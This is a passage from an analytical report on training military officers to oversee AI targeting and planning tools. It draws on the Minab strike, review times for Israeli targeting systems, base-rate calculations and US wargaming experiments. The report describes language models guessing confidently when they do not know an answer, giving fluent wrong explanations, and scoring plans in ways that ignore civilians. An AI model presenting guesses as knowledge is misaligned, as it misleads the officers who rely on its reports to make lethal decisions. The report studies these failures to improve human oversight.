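The two sides disagree partly because the military described its rules, while the officers described what they did at one stage of the war with low-ranking suspects, on whom they said their superiors did not want to spend much time. The six anonymous officers may have exaggerated, and they can't speak for every unit. But a rule requiring independent examination doesn't prove that officers carried it out. Records of how long officers had each file open and what they looked at would settle much of the dispute, but only the military has them.

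The officers' account is more plausible given how long the reviews would take. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which a team of 20 could finish within a day. Reviewing them at 25 minutes each takes about 15,400 hours, or 64 days for the same team working 12-hour shifts. An army that wanted to attack thousands of the people on the list within weeks would have needed many more reviewers or much shorter reviews.

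Less is known about review times for Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, up from about 50 a year in Gaza before then. An officer who compared the work to a factory told Abraham that there was no time to examine a target in depth and that staff got credit for the number they produced. The military says that Gospel only makes recommendations, which an analyst compares with a separate human assessment. Here too, the disagreement is over whether analysts had time to make that assessment.

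### What better training could have caught

A well-trained officer could have caught several of the failures at Minab. An officer who had learned what Maven does not check would not have waited for it to flag old data. One taught to look at the date on an entry before its label would have had a reason to ask for a new image. Either of these small skills might have been enough at Minab, because the evidence was so easy to find. An analyst needs little training to recognise a playground in a satellite image if asked to look for one.

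Training the commanders might have helped even more. According to CNN's sources, senior officers set the warnings aside. A general who understood how quickly old entries become inaccurate could have asked how many of the first day's targets had expired data, and postponed those strikes.

Even with better training, the approving officer would not have seen the analyst's note from 2019, because it was in a tool that the target database could not read. Training also could not have made up for the nine missing members of the civilian-harm team, or for an order from Washington for more targets. An Israeli reviewer with 20 seconds per name would have gained little from better training, except to learn that 20 seconds was too little.

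An earlier disaster shows that one alert officer may not be enough to stop a mistaken strike. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but their maps and databases still placed the embassy at its old address. American officials later said that one intelligence officer had doubted the location and telephoned colleagues about it, but the call did not stop the strike. The officer needed a procedure under which one person's unanswered question would suspend an attack.

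### Checking the answer afterwards

Lewis thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the result, a problem overlooked in the debate over whether people or machines decide. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies existing routines can make such errors faster. A force that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

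The Pentagon's handling of the Minab strike supports this. A damage assessment normally has three stages. Analysts completed the first two within a week, and their findings indicated that the United States was responsible, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). In the third, analysts study all the available intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the mission. CNN's sources said this stage would almost always begin immediately after such a prominent strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

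A US official told CNN that a separate, independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources disagreed. There is a reasonable case for an independent inquiry, since the usual reviewers at the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the faulty data, but the inquiry was slow. The investigators gave CENTCOM their findings in April. In May Cooper said the work was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

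Besides the secrecy towards the public, CENTCOM reportedly let only a handful of its own officers see the interviews, so commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could not learn from them. If other entries had the same fault, the people best placed to find those entries did not know what to look for.

The Minab error also came to light in an unrepresentative way, because more than a hundred children died and video showed a Tomahawk hitting the base next door. A missile that destroys an empty building wrongly listed as a barracks leaves a similar ruin but causes no outcry, and the staff will probably record the strike as a success. To learn the real error rate, a force would have to investigate a random sample of its strikes, each as thoroughly as one that had caused a scandal. Even if CENTCOM investigated 300 of its 13,000 strikes and found no mistaken targets, an error rate of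 just under 1 per cent, or nearly 130 wrong targets, would still be possible.

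## What should officers learn in order to oversee AI?

To prevent the Minab strike, the analyst who noticed the school, the officers who prepared the target and the commanders who set the warnings aside would each have needed different skills. One general course on AI would probably have taught none of these skills well. Under the 2023 Political Declaration, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, but the declaration does not list what each of them should be able to do.

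Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, wants commanders to start by drawing a "competence line". They would decide which tasks to hand to machines, which to share with them, and which tasks soldiers must still be able to do unaided, then train and test people accordingly. In a targeting cell, for example, software might mark the lorries in a video and help an officer estimate the harm a bomb would cause, but the officer would have to judge unaided whether the file shows that the building is a depot.

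### Five roles and how to test them

In a small headquarters, one officer may fill two of these roles.

| Role | Must be able to | An examiner could |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Decide what the software may do, state how much error to accept, and stop a strike | Supply a target list with some expired entries and see which strikes the commander postpones |
| Staff officer | Trace each option to its sources and explain why the software ranked it where it did | Ask why the first option beats the second, and what would reverse the order |
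| Operator | Notice when the system is working outside the conditions of its tests, and report it | Switch the imagery from desert to snow without warning and time the report |
| Legal adviser | Separate what the evidence establishes from what the software infers | Supply a file whose only evidence is the model's output and see whether the adviser objects |
| Incident recorder | Preserve enough detail for a stranger to reconstruct the decision | Give the record to another unit and ask what happened and why |

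Such tests work only if candidates don't know which file contains the fault. They should also put candidates under strain. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks civilian studies cannot show how exhausted soldiers in danger will treat AI advice. Hay wants experiments at the Army's combat training centres, because a unit short of sleep might make far more of these errors than a rested one.

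To accept the risk of using an AI system, a commander has to know how large it is and how it compares with the risk of having people do the same task. In Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, a report on a 2019 conference, Brigadier General Ross Coffman said that soldiers scanning through a gunsight pick up only 80 to 85 per cent of what is there. A detector that finds 90 per cent would be an improvement if it didn't raise many more false alarms.

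Staff officers need to learn how to find out what an AI program counts when it ranks plans. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental US Army program that drafts courses of action and scores them in simulation. It adds ten points for destroying an enemy unit or seizing key terrain and subtracts ten for losing a friendly unit. A plan that destroys eight enemy units and loses three friendly ones would score 50 points. A plan that surrounds the enemy, destroys two units, takes two key hills and loses nobody would score 40. The program would rank the first plan higher, although the second may better fit the commander's intent, and neither score accounts for civilians. Gallitelli compares this scoring with the body counts of the Vietnam War, which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered an effective measure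 of success.

A writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, has drafted five questions for a legal adviser to run through before a strike. They cover whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, where the data came from, whether Australian rules permit the strike regardless of the assumptions built into an ally's software, and what the adviser would ask with ten more seconds. The last question is good because it brings out a doubt that the other four missed. But in the writer's scenario the adviser has only 30 seconds, or six per question. That is enough only if the staff has already prepared the answers, so the adviser also has to be able to say "I can't advise on this in the time".

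The same writer wants a record of every strike that AI recommended, including the model, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. The incident recorder should also list the targets that somebody refused, because a refusal is often the only sign of an error that the headquarters caught in time. The recorder's job resembles that of the responsible AI officer whom Probasco and colleagues recommend.

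### Asking where a claim came from

It is more useful for officers to ask who or what produced a claim, and when somebody last confirmed it, than to ask only how sure the system is. A system may give a precise confidence score based on outdated information, such as records of a building that changed hands ten years ago. The Cove suggests a spoken drill for this. Before each approval, the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and any warning about the data, and the commander acknowledges each item by name. Warnings would cover data of unknown origin, data from an ally, and a model that has recently changed.

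Suppose the operator reports an ammunition store with a confidence of 0.94, identified from an ally's database, and the date of the last check is unknown. A commander who understands the drill will stop because the date is missing. Drills can turn into recitation, so an examiner should sometimes leave out one of the items. A commander who acknowledges the rest and approves the strike has memorized the drill without understanding it.

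Checking a claim against independent sources takes more care than counting reports, because several reports may repeat the same database entry. In an exam, an officer might receive five reports, three of which rely on the same original, and have to say how many independent sources there are. The answer is three, because the reports that share an original count as one source.

Officers also catch errors by talking to each other, and automation can make them talk less. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and they talked less before deciding. An examiner should listen to the whole team as well as mark the final decision. If nobody asks a question aloud during a shift of 100 nominations, the team has probably stopped checking.

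### Confidence scores and base rates

Officers can use past cases to test whether a system's confidence scores match its record. If the headquarters has 200 past recommendations that scored about 0.9, and 150 were right, a score of 0.9 from this system means a recommendation has about a 75 per cent chance of being right. Officers also have to ask what the score refers to. A detector may give a 94 per cent confidence score that an object is a lorry, but that score doesn't measure whether the lorry carries shells.

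High scores influence people even when they know these limits. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) proposes that the screen show the recommendation but hide the score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. Headquarters could use the same method in training, since comparing an officer's judgements before and after seeing the score would show how much it influenced them.

A base rate is the share of all cases that are of the kind sought. Officers need it because they cannot work out from a detector's accuracy alone how many of its alerts are true. Suppose a detector searches 1,000 buildings in a town, of which 10 are military. It is 95 per cent accurate, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of the military buildings and clears 95 per cent of the civilian ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 military buildings and 49.5 civilian ones, so only about 16 per cent of its alerts will be true.

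| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Civilian | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

On average, only 9.5 of the 59 alerts are true, or about 16 per cent, and the rest point to civilian buildings. The detector is still useful because it reduces a search of 1,000 buildings to 59 and misses, on average, half a target. It becomes dangerous when an officer who is told it is "95 per cent accurate" treats each alert as 95 per cent certain. A program that labelled every building civilian would be 99 per cent accurate but would find no targets.

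The same calculation shows how much a second source helps. Before the search, the odds that a given building is military are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. An alert is 19 times as likely for a military building as for a civilian one (0.95 ÷ 0.05), so it changes the odds to 19 to 99. If a second source is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the detector's, its agreement multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 99, a probability of about 78 per cent. Running the same detector on the next frame of video doesn't provide an independent second source, because whatever caused an error in the first frame is still there.

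The share of alerts that are right depends on where the detector is used as well as on its accuracy. On a naval base where 400 of 1,000 buildings are military, the same detector would raise 380 true alerts and 30 false ones, so about 93 per cent would be right. The confidence score can mislead an officer for the same reason. If the developers tested the detector on equal numbers of military and civilian buildings, 95 per cent of its alerts were right, and a score of 0.95 was correct for that test. In the town, alerts with the same score would be right 16 per cent of the time. An examiner could describe one detector used in two places and ask officers in which place they would act on an alert alone.

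### New conditions and enemy tricks

A machine-learning model gives an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Stadelmann and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases. In one, a system picks out a site with high confidence because its features match past enemy activity, but civilians began moving supplies in the same pattern after the developers collected the data. In the other, a program that flags sudden changes misses a slow one, such as traffic on a road growing by a few vehicles each week. An experienced analyst might worry about both cases.

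Officers should learn to compare the situation they face with the conditions in which the AI was tested. A simple exercise is to give them the test report and 20 scenes, and ask them to sort the scenes into those the report covers and those it doesn't. They don't need to know about neural networks, but the report has to be in language they can follow.

Enemies deliberately create unfamiliar conditions. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, took part in an exercise in which a role-player in a simple disguise left a hotel by a side exit with head lowered. The model that sorted the surveillance feeds gave that camera a low priority. After another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's slightly uneven walk. Talbert also cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, where decoy artillery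 and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons and one side lost about half its force. The hotel episode is a single anecdote, but it illustrates the useful habit of going back to the raw footage when two sensors disagree.

An officer who suspects a decoy should be able to name an observation that would expose it. For example, if lorries outside a warehouse are dummies, an infrared image taken just after they appear will show cold engines. To test this skill, an exercise needs an opposing team that is allowed to study the software for a week and then try to fool it. Otherwise officers practise only against tricks that the examiners thought of.

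### Refusing, pausing and working without the system

Talbert proposes that the person who authorises a strike should first explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and pause if they can't. Somebody can check a reason like "It supplies the guns shelling the town, and the lorries leave at dawn", but not "The system rates it 0.94". Talbert accepts that the rule would be impractical in missile defence, where seconds decide the outcome, and that people under pressure may write empty sentences.

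The Cove article ends by reminding commanders, "You can say no." Refusing may be harder than it sounds. Hay points out that a commander who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong may look reckless, while one who followed it can claim to have used the best tool available. An examination can create another problem if every faulty file calls for a refusal and officers earn marks only for the faults they catch. An officer who refuses all 20 files in a set with five bad ones catches every bad file but also blocks 15 sound strikes. Examiners should therefore mark officers on the bad files they miss, the sound strikes they block and the reasons they give. A refusal for a good reason should earn credit even if the strike later proves to have been sound.

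Hay compares working without AI to navigating by map and compass when GPS fails. If the network goes down at 02:45, the officer with the depot file should be able to plot the coordinates on a paper map, measure the distance to the clinic, and ask an observer by radio what is in the yard. An examiner can check the distance and the time taken. A partial failure is a harder test because the map stays on the screen and the officer first has to notice that its positions have stopped updating.

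These skills fade, so one test at the start of a career isn't enough. At the 2019 conference, Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the US Air Force said that an annual wargame would not be enough for learning to fight when disconnected. Practice takes hours from other training, so Reid wants commanders to choose deliberately which tasks are worth it. Plotting a target by hand is probably worth the time, but copying a table of 400 grid references probably isn't.

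### What is different about language models

A language model's mistakes read as smoothly as its correct answers and can include an explanation. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a "reasoning" model that was asked how a surgeon was related to a boy, in a question that had already identified the surgeon as the boy's father. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men. It had reproduced the answer to a famous riddle that resembled the question. Newer models may well answer this question correctly, but an officer could meet the same kind of error in a summary that describes a typical ambush instead of the unusual one in the reports.

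A fluent summary also lets an officer skip useful work. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* argues that an officer who works out a decision from doctrine has to reconstruct the situation, and so makes the judgement their own. A model can supply the yes or no without that effort, and the officer may approve a decision they never had to understand. A good test is to take the summary away and ask the officer to explain the decision from the original reports.

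Rewording a question can also change a language model's answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, includes a check for this, called AA-Symmetry, in one of its indexes. It tests whether a model's decision stays consistent when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. An officer can run a small version in a minute by asking in one session whether the warehouse is a military store and in a fresh session whether it is a civilian one. If the model answers yes both times, the officer can't rely on either answer. Consistent answers prove less, because a model that relies on the outdated database entry will make the same mistake however the officer asks.

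The third weakness is guessing, and the leading models differ widely in how often they do it. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test measures factual knowledge and records how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave a rate of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

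These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. At a guessing rate of 59 per cent, it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and says "I don't know" to 16, so 28 per cent of the 84 answers an officer receives are wrong. At a rate of 4 per cent, the officer receives about 62 answers, fewer than two of them wrong, and about 38 replies of "I don't know". The second model is much safer for compiling a target file, even if the officer has to go back to the records more often.

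A more accurate model is not necessarily less likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the same test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its overall index in October, it gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience twice the weight of not guessing, so a headquarters that buys one of the top-ranked models may get one that often guesses. A system that searches a headquarters' own files may behave differently from a model answering general questions. Officers can roughly estimate how often their own system invents answers by asking it about 20 facilities that do not exist and counting how many it describes.

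### How technical does an officer need to be?

Almost nobody in this debate wants officers to write code. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026), a guide from a NATO-accredited air power centre, is meant to help commanders ask the right questions without making them AI engineers. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, says future commanders do not need to be programmers. The dispute is over how to divide officers' limited training time between learning how the software works and practising military judgement, and how much to leave to specialists.

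Stadelmann and colleagues hold that everyone involved needs a basic understanding of machine learning so they can anticipate where errors are likely. Someone who knows that a model fits patterns in past examples will expect trouble when it is first used in snow. In a Modern War Institute article, retired General James Mingus, a former vice chief of staff of the US Army, and Major Zak Daker argue that leaders must understand the technology's mechanics, limits and failure modes so they can step in when it goes wrong. In DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026*, Major General Matthew Cogbill, an American division commander, says of data literacy that "you have to train everybody".

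The evidence for this position is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more. In the West Point study, a background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. A good course might do better, but general technical knowledge does not seem enough to make people catch errors.

Others worry more about judgement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition by making decisions, so officers who habitually defer to software will never acquire it. They want military academies to make officers write out their reasoning, have colleagues challenge it, log signs of bias and keep a way of working without computers. Combes (2025), in *Educating Tomorrow's Leaders*, reports a similar concern, the "experience bypass problem". Mingus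 and Daker estimate that leaders have spent perhaps 80 per cent of their time processing data, and want AI to take over most of that work. The work is tedious, but comparing hundreds of reports by hand also teaches lieutenants to recognise doubtful ones.

Combes, of the Baltic Defence College in Estonia, adds practical reasons not to build courses around particular systems. The systems militaries use are classified, colleges can't afford equivalents, and curricula change only once a year while AI advances monthly.

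The experimental evidence favours skill at the task itself. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. By the rough estimate from the West Point data, out of 50 wrong recommendations, cadets would accept about 17 fewer than young civilians would. About 12 of those 17 come from the cadets' better first judgements and only about five from their greater resistance to bad advice. If the assumptions behind this estimate hold, an hour spent learning to recognise aircraft would do more good than an hour on how neural networks learn.

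Experience also has limits. No amount of time in the field will show officers that 50 of 59 alerts are false, so they must be taught to calculate it.

The remaining option is to concentrate the deeper knowledge in a few people. *Army Creating New Artificial Intelligence-Focused Occupational Specialty and Officer Field* (2025) reports US Army plans for a specialist occupation and an officer career field, and Gallitelli suggests putting AI advisers on the staff. The Army's doctrine writers already work with a "master gunner", a colleague trained in language models. Lawrence reports that they kept one useful sentence from three paragraphs that a tool produced, and that an official, Creed, insisted that people review every line, which requires that they "know their business". Specialists can keep up with monthly changes, which a staff college can't. But no published trial compares headquarters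 with and without them, and most of the Pentagon's Responsible AI posts were vacant in early 2026. A specialist may also be unavailable in the middle of the night.

Bakx (2026) argues in *System Literacy* that both sides define the subject too narrowly, because an officer also has to understand how the software fits with the procedures, incentives and habits around it. Minab supports this view, since some staff reportedly relied on Maven for a check that its maker said it was not meant to perform. A one-page list of what the system checks, what it doesn't, and who does the rest might have corrected that belief, while a lecture on neural networks or twenty years in the field would not have.

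On this evidence, every officer in the chain needs a short common core of training in base rates, confidence scores, dates and sources, plus that list for each system they use. Most of the remaining training time should go to realistic cases with hidden faults. Specialists can study how each new model behaves, as long as they rewrite the list before the night shift uses the model.

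## How are officers trained today, and does the training work?

Most of the AI training that armed forces describe publicly teaches people to use the software, and much less of it has them look for hidden faults in realistic cases. An officer can learn to write excellent prompts and get a clearer summary of the file on a warehouse, but still not ask when anyone last checked what the building holds.

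### Courses and careers

At West Point, all cadets from the class of 2029 onwards take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI, in their first year. In a second compulsory course, CY305, they do projects with generative AI, according to West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Cadets outside engineering can take three more courses, which progress from programming to data handling to building AI models.

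West Point also offers an *Artificial Intelligence Minor*, which requires three technical courses and two electives. Cadets choose one elective from three courses on ethics, history and innovation, and the other from a list of 18. That list includes human-computer interaction and decision analysis, but also cloud computing and linear algebra, so a cadet could complete the minor without taking a course on how people make decisions with machines.

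West Point describes what these courses cover but doesn't describe any test in which a cadet has to reject a faulty recommendation. The results of the cadets who did well in the May 2025 experiment there aren't evidence about AI105 either, because the experiment took place before the class of 2029 arrived that summer.

All US marines, including reservists, must take a much shorter online course by the end of 2026. It lasts 45 minutes, doesn't have to be repeated, and "emphasizes awareness rather than technical expertise", according to the official notice quoted in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates 'Basic AI' training course for all troops* (2026). Intermediate and advanced courses were still in development in May. Forty-five minutes is long enough to explain that a database entry can be out of date, but so short a course could also do harm, given what Horowitz and Kahn found about people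 who know only a little about AI.

The Pentagon as a whole is also still creating some "very basic" but required AI training, Graham (2026) reports in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515*, Congress also ordered it to add AI to its compulsory cybersecurity training.

Specialists get far more training. At the end of 2025 the Army created a career field for AI officers, 49B, and in January 2026 it began selecting volunteers. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) says they receive graduate-level training and practise building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. It does not say how long the training lasts or how the Army will assess it. The Army has also created a robotics technician role, whose duties include teaching others about AI, and commissioned technology executives from companies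 such as Meta and Palantir as lieutenant colonels (DefenseScoop, 2025). A Palantir executive may understand Maven better than any career soldier, but is badly placed to give independent advice on whether it works.

The Air Force comes closest to requiring proof of skill. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* describes a new plan that would require people who hold or seek AI-related jobs to demonstrate their ability, not just complete a course. That should produce better specialists, but a commander who approves strikes with AI advice may not count as holding an AI-related job, and people outside those jobs would need only a basic understanding of AI.

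The Royal Australian Air Force has a learning page about American experiments with AI in battle management. Its stated outcomes are to explore the effect of AI on combat effectiveness and to consider how it might improve future fighting. Both focus on the benefits. A third outcome, such as naming two ways the software's plans went wrong, would have been easy to add, because an American general had publicly described one of them.

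### An AI umpire at Fort Leavenworth

The US Army's Command and General Staff College in Kansas trains mid-career officers for senior staff work. On 12 November 2025, 32 of its students, including some from other countries, played a war game in which an AI program decided the results of each move. Some of the instructors and students behind the game describe it in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Williams, Joyce and colleagues, 2026).

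The students had two hours of instruction on writing prompts and overriding the AI. Over three days, two staff groups of 16 drew up plans for a task force facing a well-armed enemy in the Pacific. In the game, they entered each unit's task and location in a spreadsheet, and the program returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel and intelligence. They then met for 60 to 90 seconds to check the output before the next turn.

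Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs three to five minutes to read a reply of that length. The short meetings could therefore work as a check only if the officers had read the reply beforehand or divided the reading among themselves.

The students did find errors. They made the enemy's weapons deadlier when the model underestimated enemy missile salvoes, corrected overly optimistic loss estimates, and enforced a rule that supply bases stay put unless somebody orders them to move. The program also found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students responsible for supplies had missed. This gave the students practice in overseeing AI as well as using it, and two hours is not long for that. But Williams and colleagues don't count the errors the students missed, so we can't tell from their account whether two hours was enough.

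The college measured speed more clearly. The AI-assisted groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups using traditional methods completed two at most. Williams and colleagues call this a fivefold increase, but they also give nine as the combined total for the two AI-assisted groups. If those two groups played separately, they averaged four and a half turns each, a little more than double the best traditional group.

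They also argue that nine turns were equivalent to 900, because the program simulated each one many times. Repeating a simulation shows how much luck can change the result, but every run relies on the same assumptions, so repetition won't correct an error such as underestimating enemy missiles.

The AI-assisted officers identified 40 per cent more risks and alternative developments, according to the same article. This is encouraging for the quality of the plans, but it does not show that the officers became better at finding risks, since the program may have suggested many of the extra ones.

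In the Army's news release on the game, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, Hauck (2026) mistakenly credits the program with "128,000 different data points". The actual figure was 128,000 tokens, the amount of text the model can take in at once. A model that reaches this limit can lose track of earlier events, and the students had to remind it of the situation when that happened. Hauck also reports that the college's School of Advanced Military Studies ran a multi-day module on applying AI, which students again helped to develop.

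### What the exercises measured

The US Air Force has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers watch battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and then build tools to help them. In the second sprint, in July 2025, six company teams and one military team worked on matching weapons to targets. The organisers compared the speed, quantity and quality of people's work with and without AI, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

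The third sprint, two months later, extended this to complete plans of action, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 2026). In May 2026 a larger experiment, MASH, linked three kinds of tool in sequence. The first identified what the sensors had found, the second matched forces to it, and the last produced plans (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

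Germany had tried a similar idea in February 2022 during Kalkar Sky, an exercise to certify a German air headquarters for NATO's rapid-reaction force. The commander could choose between plans from the human staff and plans from an AI program trained on thousands of scenarios. Meeuwissen (2025), a former planner at a NATO-accredited air power centre, writes in *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence* that the program attacked only known targets and ignored darkness and weather.

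| Exercise | Speed | Quality | Errors people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar Sky, 2022 | AI produced a limited air plan in 30 seconds | "Successful" on a very small scale | No figure given |
| DASH 2, 2025 | About 8 seconds for AI, 16 minutes for people | AI about as accurate as people | No figure given |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Under a minute for AI, about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, 48% of people's | No figure given |
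| Fort Leavenworth, 2025 | Nine turns with AI, at most two without | 40% more risks and alternatives found | Corrections described but misses not counted |
| MASH, 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | Analysis continuing in mid-2026 | No figure given |

The gains in speed are too large to dismiss, but the results on quality should be interpreted more carefully. After the second sprint, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that some of the AI's plans were not viable. For example, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the target was under cloud (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

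In the third sprint, the simulation still could not fully include weather, so organisers used written cards to announce effects such as a closed airfield. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that developers had solved the problem with clouds. It also describes only the best tool.

The number of options also creates work. In the second sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, a tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and the Department of War says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid, and at 90 per cent, 30 still would be. No commander will read 300 plans, so the method for choosing the few they see needs as much testing as the plans.

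Henley reports that the operators' trust rose during the third sprint. One of them, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said her trust increased because some plans were "about 80% solutions". Trusting a tool more after seeing it work is reasonable. To know whether her trust was at the right level, the Air Force would have had to compare the plans she accepted with the plans she should have accepted.

The most recent sprint, reported in September 2026, also collected workload data, and its leader said well-designed tools can free an operator's mental capacity (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Officers could use that capacity to check the software, or a headquarters could give them more tasks instead. The captain who completed five or six taskings in MASH instead of one had eight to 12 minutes for each.

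These experiments already have realistic simulations, trained operators and groups working without AI. To measure oversight, the organisers would need to plant some faulty recommendations and count how many the operators accept.

### GenWar

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is building war games around language models in a project called GenWar. In GenWar TTX, AI agents play advisers and enemy leaders in discussions with human commanders. In GenWar Sim, players describe a move in plain English, and the software translates it into commands for AFSIM, a physics-based government simulation (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025).

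In GenWar Sim, the simulation calculates whether a missile hits, whereas in the game at Fort Leavenworth the language model worked out the result using probability tables. GenWar Sim's language model can still misunderstand an order, but a player can catch the mistake by comparing the order with the commands the model produced.

Players get a result in about a minute, compared with months for a traditional simulation study, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*. They can also go back a turn and try something else. Kevin Mather, who runs the project, told Defense News that it offers "70% to 80% solutions" that speed up learning, and that his team would not claim its AI players make optimal decisions (carried in Army Times, 2025).

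Mather also considers it an open question how well a model can imitate a real adversary. If it imitates one badly, officers who play hundreds of games could get better at beating the model without getting better at beating a real adversary. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Defense News that developers hadn't tested the common models enough on strategy and statecraft. The project's leaders say users are enthusiastic but cautious, and have not published a measurement of what players learn.

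The US Army War College has similarly used AI to write detailed responses to students' moves in a game. Participating faculty judged the game a success, according to the college's journal War Room. Teachers can tell whether a class was engaged, but they need a test to find out whether students now catch more errors.

### What GenAI.mil's users learn

Far more people in the US forces learn about AI from GenAI.mil than from any of these games. The Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025 to give its staff commercial language models for everyday work. Six months later, Emil Michael, the under secretary, said 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026).

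That was probably the number who had tried it. The Department of War (2026) said that more than 1.6 million people "have used" the platform in its first six months. In September Michael's deputy James Mazol put the total at 1.7 million, of whom about half a million used AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A figure of more than two million users in a single week appeared a day later (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two September figures can't both be right unless officials count users differently.

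By June, about one in 30 of the platform's 1.5 million users, or 50,000 people, had signed up for training on it, and there was a waiting list. The Department of War says its free sessions are "designed to build confidence in using AI". Google, which supplies one of the models, runs sessions jointly with the Pentagon's AI office, according to Google Cloud.

Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes one such workshop, held at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma in July 2026. Instructors taught prompt writing and showed how to build an assistant that answers questions from a single document, such as the rules on uniforms. They also told attendees that users were still responsible for verifying the output. Joint Base San Antonio reports that the platform gives users a similar reminder, and quotes Hegseth's instruction that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single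 day".

These sessions are good training in using AI. Basing an assistant's answers on one authoritative document is sensible because the user can look up the passage it cites. But reminding users to verify the answers doesn't teach them how. An instructor could spend 20 minutes having the class use an assistant loaded with last year's uniform rules, to see who notices that the rules are out of date.

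Most of GenAI.mil's work is low-stakes; a wrong answer about a uniform, for example, does little damage. Michael stressed that these users were ordinary employees, not combat staff, and gave job descriptions and reports to Congress as examples of their work. However, Mazol said the Pentagon would also put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks. Staff who have spent a year accepting fluent answers about travel claims may accept answers on those networks just as readily.

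### A trial of oversight training

None of these programmes has shown that its training makes officers better at catching AI errors. The West Point experiment compared cadets with civilians and did not test a course. A staff college could test whether such training works by running a randomised trial at modest cost.

The college would randomly assign officers to three groups and give each group the same number of training hours. The first would learn to oversee AI, with practice on base rates, dates, sources and faulty files. The second would learn to use it, much as GenAI.mil's users do. The third would have no AI lessons and would practise the underlying task, using photographs and records to judge what a building is for. If the first and third groups did equally well, the college would know that performance depended on skill at the task.

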